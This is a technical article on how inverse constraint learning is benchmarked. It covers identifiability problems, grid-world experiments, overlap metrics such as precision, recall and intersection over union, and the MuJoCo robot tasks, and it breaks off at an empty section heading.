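# Benchmarks and recovery metrics for inverse constraint learning

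## What inverse constraint learning recovers and how it can be checked

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is the problem of using recordings of an expert's behaviour to work out which limits the expert was obeying. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. Nobody would think to tell a human helper this rule, and many such rules are hard to write as a formula. But they do affect behaviour. An expert who obeys a limit sometimes passes up an available reward, and ICL methods attribute the missed reward to a limit. When the learner trains its policies by reinforcement learning, the problem is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL).

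Researchers hope to reuse the learned constraint for other tasks and robots, so they want to recover the constraint itself rather than copy the expert's behaviour. This makes the methods hard to test, because a learner that has found the right constraint will behave like the expert, but so will many that have found a wrong one.

### Rewards, costs and thresholds

The setting is a Markov decision process, the usual model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, an agent in a state $s$ (for example, its position and speed) takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state according to the environment's dynamics. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from the expert.

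A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\epsilon,$$

where $T$ is the last step and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. In words: collect as much reward as possible on average, while the average accumulated cost stays at or below the threshold. A common way to solve this is to train on the combined signal $r-\lambda c$ and to adjust the penalty weight $\lambda$ along the way, raising it while the policy's cost is too high and lowering it otherwise. PPO-Lagrange, the workhorse of many of the experiments, does this on top of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

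If costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, the constraint is hard, meaning the agent may never take an action that carries a cost. A threshold above zero makes it soft. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, explain the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". As a hard constraint, the rule applies to every episode, while as a soft constraint it applies only to the average across episodes. The distinction affects scoring because an expert under a soft constraint can exceed the limit in some episodes, and a perfect imitator will do the same. Most early work dealt with hard constraints, which suit deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of a violation to zero.

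### The learning loop

ICL runs the problem backwards. The learner has the reward, an environment or simulator to practise in, and a set of demonstrations. It has to come up with the cost function. Most methods alternate between two jobs, training a policy and adjusting the constraint:

1. Train a policy that maximises the known reward under the current constraint. In the first round there is usually no constraint worth the name, so the policy simply goes for the most reward.
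2. Run this policy and compare where it goes with where the expert went.
3. Raise the cost of the states and actions that only the learner visits, and keep the cost low along the expert's trajectories.
4. Train again under the new constraint, and repeat until the learner's behaviour matches the expert's.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a cartoon. Two bridges lead to a goal, and the reward favours the lower one because it is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator contains no lion, so in the first round the learner takes the lower bridge. The algorithm compares the two routes and raises the cost of the lower bridge because the expert never uses it. In the next round, the upper bridge is the best remaining route.

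The constraint in their method is a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ with outputs between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). They train it by following the gradient

$$\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\,g_\theta(\tau)}_{\text{expert term}}\;-\;\underbrace{\operatorname*{mean}_{\tau\in\mathcal{B}}\,g_\theta(\tau)}_{\text{learner term}},\qquad g_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau),$$

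in which $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of expert trajectories, $\mathcal{B}$ is a batch of trajectories from the current learner, and $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs along a trajectory. The expert term pushes outputs towards "allowed" and the learner term pushes them towards "forbidden". Where both go equally often, the two cancel. Where neither goes, there is no term at all, and the network's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate and on whatever regularisation the designers added.

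The loop stops when behaviours match, and the existing guarantees are mostly about behaviour too. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their procedure converges to a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided that only one policy attains the expert's reward. They do not prove that the learned cost function is the expert's, and even the guarantee about trajectories does not cover the approximation they run in practice, though they report that it still converges in their experiments. Kim and colleagues prove a different and in some ways more useful result: with enough rounds, one of the learned constraints yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint at most slightly more than the expert does. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang,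 Chou and Chiu, October 2026) still lists the scarcity of theoretical guarantees on recovery accuracy among the weaknesses of ICRL.

### Why the reward is assumed known

If the learner did not know the expert's goal, the detour over the upper bridge could mean that something on the lower one is dangerous or that the expert likes the view from the upper one, and both explanations would fit the data perfectly. Gaurav and colleagues fix the reward in advance for this reason, and nearly all work on ICL also fixes it. Anwar and colleagues add the practical argument that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the "do this" part is often easy to write by hand, which leaves only the prohibitions to be learned.

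Inverse constraint learning usually assumes that the expert's reward function is known, but real experts do not come with one. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) raises this objection and offers a method that does not need a known reward. Its policies stay within combinations of behaviour that the demonstrations have shown to be safe. Kim and colleagues reply that a learner confined to replaying the expert cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) also drops the assumption, inferring a task reward and a constraint together. A known reward is still the default, however. Zhang and colleagues assume one in their main setting, as do Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings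 with unknown constraints*.

Knowing the reward removes the confusion between preferences and constraints, but it does not determine which constraint applied. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the field's first common benchmark, therefore goes too far in describing the assumption of a known reward as a way to guarantee identifiability, meaning that the data single out one answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author, acknowledges this and calls the problem ill-posed.

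### Many constraints, one set of demonstrations

In the two-bridge example, several different forbidden sets fit the expert's demonstrations equally well. Suppose the map is a grid and the lower bridge is three tiles long. The lion can reach all three tiles, so they are the true forbidden set. The expert always walks the shortest route over the upper bridge. A learner that forbids only the middle tile of the lower bridge arrives at the same route, because nobody can cross that bridge without stepping on the middle tile. A learner that forbids the whole lower bridge also arrives at that route, as does one that forbids every tile on the map except those the expert stepped on.

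Left to itself, the usual objective favours the last of them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the expert as noisily optimal: among the trajectories that a constraint set $C$ permits, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its reward. For $N$ demonstrations that all respect $C$, the likelihood is

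$$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^{N}}\prod_{\xi\in\mathcal{D}}e^{R(\xi)},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$ and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted trajectories. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed. The only way to raise the likelihood is to shrink $Z(C)$, which means forbidding more trajectories, and the best score goes to the constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do.

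The second standard ingredient is therefore a preference for small constraints. Scobee and Sastry add one elementary constraint at a time (a single state, action or feature). They always choose the one that rules out the most probable undemonstrated behaviour, and stop when another addition barely improves the fit. Anwar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pulls the network's outputs towards "allowed". In their benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues write that the goal is to "recover the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert data".

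However, the smallest constraint set that explains the demonstrations may not be the true one. On the bridge, forbidding any one of the three tiles is enough to explain a perfectly optimal expert, but all three are forbidden. Noisy experts help a little. If they sometimes wander, and hundreds of demonstrations contain no step onto the near end of the lower bridge, that absence is weak evidence that the tile is forbidden. Demonstrations give no evidence of a rule that no expert was tempted to break. If the lion also guards a far corner of the map, no method will learn this from these walks, and a learner that prefers small constraint sets will treat the corner as safe.

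The dynamics create a different ambiguity. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two sets of states. The failure set contains the states in which the constraint is already violated (the car has hit the tree). The backward reachable tube is larger and contains every state from which a violation can no longer be avoided (the car is a metre from the tree at full speed). An expert who never enters the failure set never enters the tube either, because failure is certain to follow from the tube. Staying out of the tube also keeps the expert out of the failure set, because the tube contains it. The two constraints therefore allow the same policies and have the same optimal ones, so they cannot be distinguished using safe demonstrations. They do differ in how they respond to a change in the dynamics, since changing the car's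 brakes makes the tube grow or shrink but leaves the failure set the same.

More varied demonstrations narrow the set of possible constraints, and Kim and colleagues calculate how many would be enough to identify the constraint fully. Their sufficient condition requires as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must limit every policy, and no policy can be a mixture of the others. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, that means 648 experts with different goals. Even then, the answer is unique only up to scale, since multiplying a cost function and its threshold by the same positive number changes nothing. They conclude that exact recovery is "a red herring on realistic problems" and recommend aiming for safe, well-performing policies. This is reasonable if only the policy will be used, but less so if the constraint will be applied in another setting.

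### What a test can compare

One test compares the learned constraint with the true one. In a grid, this means counting tiles and using set-overlap measures such as precision and recall. Another test compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's by training an imitation policy, which maximises the known reward under the learned constraint. The test records how often this policy breaks the true constraint (the violation rate) and how much reward it collects before doing so (the feasible reward). A transfer test counts violations by a policy trained under the learned constraint in a new setting, with a different reward, map, body or dynamics.

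The bridge example shows how much the answers can differ. In the new setting, there is a coin somewhere on the map that is valuable enough to be worth a detour.

| Tiles the learner forbids | Same route as the expert? | Overlap with the true set | Coin at the near end of the lower bridge | Coin on the open bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle tile of the lower bridge | Yes | Finds 1 of 3 tiles, no false alarms | Takes the coin and meets the lion | Takes the coin |
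| Whole lower bridge (the truth) | Yes | Exact | Leaves the coin | Takes the coin |
| Everything off the expert's route | Yes | Finds all 3 tiles, and nearly all other forbidden tiles are false alarms | Leaves the coin | Leaves the coin: no violation, reward lost |

All three learners pass a comparison of behaviour on the original task. The overlap measures distinguish them, as long as one looks at missed tiles and false alarms together. The new setting distinguishes them only if the new task tests tiles where their constraints differ, and counting violations alone would never detect the learner that forbids too much.

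Transfer also shows why it matters whether the learner has recovered a constraint or only a penalty. In an example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the best path earns 10 but passes through a state the expert avoids, and the second-best earns 9 and goes around it. A learner could reproduce the expert's behavior by forbidding the state or by attaching a penalty of, say, 1.5 to it, which lowers the first path's total to 8.5. If the reward for going around then drops to 8, the learner with the constraint still goes around, but the learner with the penalty goes through the state because 8.5 is more than 8.

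A learned constraint can be compared with the true one only if the true one is known. For real experts it is not known. No one can list the exact limits that human drivers observe, for example. Liu and colleagues therefore generate the expert demonstrations for their benchmark instead of using real-world recordings. They add a constraint to each environment by writing a cost function that returns 1 when an action violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. They then train an expert with access to this cost (using PPO-Lagrange where states and actions are continuous) and record its runs, marking those that violate the constraint so that they can exclude them. The learner receives the demonstrations and the reward but not the constraint.

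Like the overlap measures, the violation rate can be computed only when the true constraint is known. With recorded human behaviour, the learner's trajectories can be compared only with the human ones unless further assumptions are made. Even when the true constraint is known, a benchmark may not compare the learned constraint with it. For their main results, Liu and colleagues follow Anwar and colleagues and judge a recovered constraint by whether its imitation policy earns a high reward with few violations of the true constraint.

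## Grid worlds with hidden obstacles

A grid world is a map of square cells on which an agent walks from a start to a goal. Experimenters hide a few forbidden cells in it, record walks by an expert who knows where they are, and test whether a learning algorithm can find the forbidden cells from those walks. A grid has only a few dozen cells, so experimenters can easily compare the learned constraint with the true one cell by cell. Liu and colleagues say grids are the most popular test environments because they are simple and interpretable, but warn that results from grids are hard to carry over to large, continuous state spaces.

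### Adding constraints one at a time

Scobee and Sastry used a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right corner, and can move one cell in any of eight directions. Its reward is minus the distance travelled. Some cells are coloured green or blue, and the hidden constraints forbid certain cells, moves and colours. The learner receives the map, the reward and 100 walks sampled from the noisily optimal expert model described above.

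The method then repeats four steps:

1. Take a walker who obeys only the constraints found so far, and compute what share of its walks would ever touch each cell, use each move or step on each colour.
2. Discard every candidate that occurs in even one demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Check how much this improved the fit to the demonstrations. If the improvement is at or below a set threshold, drop the candidate and stop.

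Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrated walks and the walks expected under the constraint set $C$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathcal D}\,\|\,P_C)=\sum_{\xi}P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)\log\frac{P_{\mathcal D}(\xi)}{P_C(\xi)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. They prefer it to the likelihood because the likelihood also depends on how many demonstrations there are.

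Suppose that a share $p$ of the expected walks touch a candidate. Forbidding the candidate removes those walks and multiplies the probability of every other walk by $1/(1-p)$. None of the demonstrations touches the candidate, so the divergence falls by exactly $-\log(1-p)$. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 for this decrease, so with natural logarithms, a new constraint has to rule out about 9.5% of the walks still expected.

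In the main run, the method selected colour, move and cell constraints that agreed with the true ones, but it did not find all of them. It left out a ban on the diagonal move up and to the left. That move is almost useless to a walker heading for the bottom-right corner, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 independent draws. Their "false positive rate", the share of selected constraints that are wrong, fell as demonstrations were added and rose as the threshold was lowered. More demonstrations also generally brought the expected walks closer to the observed ones. However, with fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit could be very close even though the share of wrong constraints was high. A learner can therefore reproduce the recorded behaviour very well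 by selecting wrong constraints that fit accidents in a small sample.

If a fraction $p$ of the expert's walks cross a harmless cell, the chance that $N$ independent walks all miss it is $(1-p)^N$. For $p$ = 9.5%, this is about 37% with 10 walks and less than 0.01% with 100. The map has about ninety candidates (81 cells, eight moves and the colours), so some harmless ones may well be missing from all 10 walks by chance.

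The synthetic test also favours the learner, because the demonstrations come from the same model of noisy behaviour that the learner assumes. In their second experiment, which lacks this advantage, Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot square cells. They estimated the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle, rather than writing it by hand. The method found an obstacle in the middle of the floor, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three cells outside it.

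The stopping rule explains the missing cells. Once the marked cells make the rest of the obstacle hard to reach, too few expected walks cross the remaining cells to pass the threshold. A lower threshold would add those cells but, as Scobee and Sastry acknowledge, could also add more false alarms. The three existing false alarms may be due to the small sample. If each volunteer contributed one walk, there was about a one-in-five chance that all 16 would miss a harmless cell that lies on 9.5% of normal walks.

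### Matching policies and oversized maps

Liu and colleagues included a smaller grid in an appendix to their benchmark, with 7 by 7 cells and four different maps of forbidden cells. They tested four methods, which they also used on the benchmark's robots and cars:

- Binary Classifier Constraint Learning (BC2L) trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the learner's.
- Maximum Entropy Constraint Learning (MECL) follows Scobee and Sastry's likelihood approach, in a later version that also handles continuous states and actions.
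- Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL) learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one.
- Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) turns the output of an adversarial imitation method into a penalty on the reward.

BC2L, MECL and VICRL learned policies that matched the expert's well, but the constraints they recovered differed markedly from the true ones and were too large in most settings. MECL and VICRL both have a term in their objective meant to keep the constraint small, but Liu and colleagues found that it had limited effect.

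They compared pictures of the true and recovered maps by eye. The numbers they report for the grids are violation rates and feasible rewards, which describe the policy. The pictures show that the recovered maps are wrong and usually too large, but they do not give the size of the error and cannot be used to rank two methods that are both somewhat wrong.

Liu and colleagues do not explain the excess in detail. One likely cause appears in the running example of their later survey, where regions that the learner marks as forbidden stay forbidden in all later rounds of the learning loop. A learner that tries several wrong paths before finding the expert's can therefore forbid a large area, even if a few cells would have been enough to block all of those paths.

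The experts may also have contributed. Scobee and Sastry's expert sometimes wandered, and its walks covered many routes of similar length. Liu and colleagues trained their grid experts by policy iteration, which picks one best action for each cell. If two routes are equally short, such an expert always takes the same one. A learner that assigns equal probability to equally good routes would treat a hundred identical walks as strong evidence that something blocks the other route.

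A more recent grid experiment has the same problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses two experts, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks, neither of which may step on water. The method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited, including one in the top right. A second expert helps show that cells the first avoided by preference are allowed, but only if the second expert visits them.

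Tests of behaviour can miss all of this. In its main grid experiment, *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) varies the probability that the environment ignores the agent's action and moves it to a random neighbouring cell. As this probability increased, the paper's method earned slightly less reward and committed slightly more violations. These results help evaluate the policy, but an oversized constraint map could produce the same curves.

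### Measuring the overlap

Replacing the visual comparison with numbers requires only four counts. A true positive (TP) is a forbidden cell that the learner marked, and a false positive (FP) is an allowed cell that it marked. A false negative (FN) is a forbidden cell that it missed, and a true negative (TN) is an allowed cell that it left alone. The usual measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},$$

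$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN},\qquad \text{intersection over union}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of cells the learner marked as forbidden that are forbidden, and recall is the share of forbidden cells that it marked. The false-positive rate is the share of allowed cells that it marked as forbidden. Accuracy is the share of all cells with the right label. Intersection over union divides the number of cells that are both marked and forbidden by the number that are marked, forbidden or both, so it ignores allowed cells that the learner left unmarked.

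In an example 7-by-7 grid, 5 of the 49 cells are forbidden. A learner marks 15 cells as forbidden, 4 of them correctly. That makes 4 true positives, 11 false positives, 1 false negative and 33 true negatives. The table compares this learner with three others on the same map.

| What the learner marks | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
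| 15 cells, 4 of them correct | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| One cell, correct | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Everything except an 11-cell route | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Accuracy is a poor choice here. Most cells are allowed, so a learner that marks nothing gets 0.90 and beats the one that found four of the five forbidden cells. The false-positive rate has a similar weakness, because dividing by the many allowed cells makes 11 false alarms look modest. Scobee and Sastry use the same name for one minus the precision, which would be 0.73 for the first learner instead of 0.25. Comparing false-positive rates across papers therefore requires checking which denominator each paper uses.

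Intersection over union is the best single number of the five because it penalises both misses and false alarms, but it does not show which occurred. The learner with 15 cells scores 0.25 and the learner with one correct cell scores 0.20, although the first forbids far too much and the second far too little. These failures are very different for someone who wants to reuse the constraint, so precision and recall should also be reported.

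Intersection over union is also zero for every answer that shares no cell with the truth, and it does not reflect the size of the learned costs. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a version weighted by the learned costs, which runs from −1 to 1 and reserves negative values for answers with no overlap. By October 2026, researchers had also applied overlap scores to continuous mazes, where *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* uses them to test a method called CF-KKT.

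### A wrong map with no violations

The learner with 15 marked cells can still behave perfectly. In the map below, the agent has to get from S to G by moving up, down, left or right, and it receives a reward of −1 for each move. The true constraint is a wall of five cells in the middle column. The learner correctly marked the four cells labeled X and missed the one labeled m. The cells labeled f are its 11 false alarms.

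```
row 1    .  .  .  .  .  .  .
row 2    .  .  .  X  .  .  .
row 3    S  .  .  X  .  .  G
row 4    .  .  .  X  .  .  .
row 5    .  .  .  X  .  .  .
row 6    f  f  .  m  .  f  f
row 7    f  f  f  f  f  f  f
```

Without a constraint, the agent would walk straight along row 3 in 6 moves and hit the wall. With the true constraint, the best route goes around the top of the wall and takes 10 moves. The learned constraint leaves a hole in the wall at m, but going through it takes 12 moves, so an agent that maximises reward still takes the 10-move route. The false alarms are all in the bottom two rows, where the agent has no reason to go. The imitation policy therefore has a violation rate of zero and collects exactly the expert's reward, even though nearly three quarters of the cells in its constraint are wrong.

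If S and G move down two rows, the errors start to affect the agent's route. The shortest route that respects the true wall now goes around the bottom and takes 10 moves. The learned constraint closes the bottom row and leaves the hole open, so the agent takes the 8-move route through the hole and breaks the true constraint in every episode.

### What the demonstrations leave open

One might hope to fix the learned map with more demonstrations. How much they help depends on whether an expert would have crossed the cell in question if it had been allowed. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to make this precise for the case of a single candidate constraint. Let $q$ be the probability, before seeing any data, that the cell is forbidden. Let $\Phi$ be the probability that an expert who is free to enter the cell does so on a given walk.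 After $N$ independent walks that all avoid the cell, the probability that it is forbidden is

$$P(\text{forbidden}\mid N\text{ walks avoid it})=\frac{q}{q+(1-\Phi)^N(1-q)}.$$

(The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but Bayes' rule gives a plus.) Five forbidden cells out of 49 suggest a starting probability of about 0.10. With 100 demonstrations, the results are:

| Share of unconstrained walks that would cross the cell | Probability that the cell is forbidden |
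|---|---|
| 10% | above 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.11 |

If none of 100 demonstrations crosses a cell on a popular route, the cell is almost certainly blocked. When only one walk in a thousand would cross the cell if it were free, the same evidence raises the probability that it is blocked from 0.10 to just 0.11, and 1,000 demonstrations would raise it to only 0.23. If no sensible route crosses the cell, $\Phi$ is practically zero and the probability stays at 0.10 however many demonstrations there are. A learner's treatment of such a cell therefore depends on its prior assumptions or its regularisation.

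The formula covers one constraint at a time. With several, another error is possible, because a true obstacle also keeps the expert away from the harmless cells around and behind it. Until the learner finds the obstacle, it predicts visits to those cells and may mark one of them as a constraint to account for the missing visits. Something like this happened in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), which applies Scobee and Sastry's approach to a grid with random slips and 100 simulated demonstrations. The fifth constraint the method selected was correct, but the sixth was not. The remaining true constraints lay outside the area that the demonstrations covered, and the method instead selected a cell on the edge of that area.

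In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) represent this uncertainty by inferring a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single best constraint. In a grid, each cell then has a probability of being forbidden. They report more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. They also suggest using the distribution for active learning, in which the learner requests further demonstrations where it is most uncertain. In the example above, it could request a walk that starts in row 5.

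A probability per cell allows a fairer score, since a learner that gives a remote cell its prior probability of 0.10 has made no false claim about it. The advantage disappears if the experimenter converts the probabilities back into a set by marking everything above some cut-off. It also depends on what the probability means. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, learn a penalty for every cell, move and colour and then convert each penalty $w$ into a probability,

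$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the rewards. A cell with a penalty of zero gets a probability of about 0.27, no matter whether a thousand walks have crossed it or none has come near it. The number is a rescaled penalty, and it does not distinguish a cell known to be harmless from one about which nothing is known.

### Should remote cells count?

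It seems unfair to penalize a learner for missing a constraint that the demonstrations contain no information about, as Glazier and colleagues argue. They write that a group of blocked cells in a far corner may be near no demonstration and no reasonable path, so a learner that looks for the smallest explanation will have many false negatives. They conclude that the false-negative rate is not meaningful and report only false positives and the KL divergence from the demonstrations.

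Glazier and colleagues are right that low recall can reflect poor data rather than a bad method, but their results are hard to interpret without recall. On randomly generated grids with six forbidden cells and sets of 100 demonstrations, they find that their method almost never adds a constraint that does not exist, but they do not report how many of the six it found. A learner that marked no cells would also have a perfect false-positive score. The KL divergence would detect that failure, because the learner's walks would go through the obstacles, but it would not detect missed cells if the learner had found just enough of the others to force the expert's route. In their comparison of cut-offs on the original 9-by-9 grid, counting a cell as forbidden only when its probability exceeded 0.7 gave fewer false positives than a cut-off of 0.6 but a worse fit to the demonstrations, because too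 few cells counted as forbidden.

The argument also applies to false alarms, which Glazier and colleagues do count. The demonstrations provide no more information about a harmless cell in the far corner than about a forbidden one. If the score leaves out misses there, it should leave out false alarms there too. That would remove all 11 false alarms in the example above, along with many of the unvisited tiles that other methods wrongly mark.

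Scoring only the cells that affect behaviour would require a rule for identifying them. An obvious rule is to count a cell if changing its status would change the expert's best route. The missed cell m would not count, since opening it leaves the best route unchanged. On the three-tile bridge from the previous section, no tile would count, because opening any one still leaves two in the way, so the rule would exclude the entire true constraint from the score. One could instead check whether the learned set as a whole leads to the same best route as the true set. But this would compare policies again, and the score would give no information about recovery beyond what the violation rate and the reward already give.

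Which cells affect behaviour also depends on the task, and a recovered constraint is supposed to be useful for more than one task. In a later experiment, Glazier and colleagues move the start, the goal and the forbidden cells to test whether penalties learned on one grid help on another. The penalties that carry over are mainly those on colours and moves, and the learner gets 50 new demonstrations, so the test does not depend much on remote cells. If only the start and goal moved, a constraint on fixed locations would have to transfer without help from colour and move penalties or new demonstrations.

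A better solution is to score every cell but report separately on cells whose status the demonstrations could reveal and cells whose status they could not. Experimenters know the true constraint, so they can compute how often an expert would cross each cell if it were allowed, and how likely the demonstrations would be to miss it by chance. Precision and recall on the first group would measure how well the method uses its data. On the second group, they would show what the method assumes when it has no data, which a user needs to know before moving the start or the goal.

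## The simulated robot suite

Liu and colleagues built the core of their benchmark from five robot control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A robot's state in these tasks has between 4 and 113 components, such as joint angles and speeds, so nobody can check every state and count the correct labels, as they could in a grid. Liu and colleagues instead score the imitation policy and show the learned constraint only in a few plots.

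### Five robots and their limits

Each task hides a single limit on the robot's position along one axis, its X-coordinate.

| Task | What the agent controls | State components | Reward at each step | Longest episode | Hidden limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | Two-legged runner | 18 | Distance moved, minus a penalty for large actions | 1,000 steps | X ≥ −3 |
| Blocked Ant | Four-legged robot | 113 | Distance from the origin, plus a bonus for staying balanced | 500 steps | X ≥ −3 |
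| Biased Pendulum | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 0.1 at X ≥ 0, rising to 1 at X ≤ −0.01 | 100 steps | X ≥ −0.015 |
| Blocked Walker | Two-legged walker | 18 | Distance moved, minus a penalty for large actions | 500 steps | X ≥ −3 |
| Blocked Swimmer | Three segments joined by two rotors | 10 | Distance moved, minus a penalty for large actions | 500 steps | X ≤ 0.5 |

The Half-Cheetah and Ant tasks come from Anwar and colleagues, who noticed that both robots run backwards more easily than forwards. The reward depends on distance but not direction, so a robot trained without the constraint tends to run backwards. Anwar and colleagues blocked the area behind the start, which forces an expert trained with the constraint to run forwards. The Walker task uses the same constraint. The Swimmer moves forwards more easily, so its task blocks the area ahead.

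In Biased Pendulum, the reward encourages moving the cart left, toward the limit. An agent that knows the limit can collect the full reward of 1 per step by balancing the pole with the cart between −0.015 and −0.01.

Liu and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment. They set each limit so that an agent unaware of it would break it in pursuit of reward, while an agent that knew it could obey it, usually earning less reward.

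The later survey by Liu and colleagues adds limits on how the robots move. The Ant has a speed limit of 0.5 in one task and a leg angular velocity limit of 1 in another. The Walker has either a speed limit of 1 or a thigh angle limit of 0.6 in either direction. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, has a leg angular velocity limit of 0.3. Researchers still use both kinds of task. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on tasks including the Half-Cheetah with the limit at −3 and the Ant with the speed limit of 0.5.

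### How the experts produce demonstrations

Liu and colleagues set aside every run in which their PPO-Lagrange expert breaks the limit, and keep collecting runs until they have enough that stay within it.

Because of this filter, the demonstrations contain fewer violations than the expert's policy normally produces. Suppose an expert crosses the limit in 20% of its runs. Its filtered demonstrations contain no violations, but a learner that copied the expert's policy perfectly would still cross the limit in 20% of its runs. A learner's violation rate is therefore best compared with the expert's unfiltered rate. Liu and colleagues plot that rate for the PPO-Lagrange agents during training.

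The filter checks the demonstrations for violations but not for quality. Liu and colleagues say that the demonstrations may not earn the highest possible reward, and in some of the easier environments the learners outperform the expert. The methods attribute missed reward to a constraint, so if an Ant runs slowly because its training stopped too early, a learner that assumes a near-optimal expert may infer that running fast is forbidden.

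### Four ways to learn the constraint

The four baselines from the grid tests differ in how they train the constraint network $\zeta(s,a)$ and in how they make the policy satisfy the learned constraint. The network's output again runs from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed).

GACL trains the network as a discriminator, which tries to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. It then adds the logarithm of the output to the reward:

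$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\zeta(s,a).$$

An output close to 0 produces a very large penalty. There is no cost threshold or adjustable penalty weight, so the policy can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. As a side effect, the agent receives a penalty at every step, because $\log\zeta$ is never positive. When the discriminator cannot tell learner from expert, it outputs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69 per step.

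BC2L also trains a classifier on expert and learner data, but it treats $1-\zeta$ as a cost and passes it to PPO-Lagrange. With equal amounts of data from both, the best possible classifier outputs

$$\zeta^{*}(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit the pair. The output describes who went where. If a learner succeeds in matching the expert, the ideal classifier gives 0.5 everywhere they go and no longer separates allowed from forbidden behaviour.

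MECL, the method of Anwar and colleagues, uses the likelihood gradient and the penalty on large constraints described earlier. It also trains its policy with PPO-Lagrange.

VICRL replaces the single output with a Beta distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1. For every state-action pair, the network outputs the distribution's two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(0.9, 0.1), for example, both have a mean of 0.9, but the second is much more spread out and represents more uncertainty. VICRL draws a value $\phi$ from the distribution and uses $1-\phi$ as the cost. A term in its objective keeps the distributions close to a chosen prior, which is meant to limit both the size of the constraint and its variance.

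### Violation rate and feasible reward

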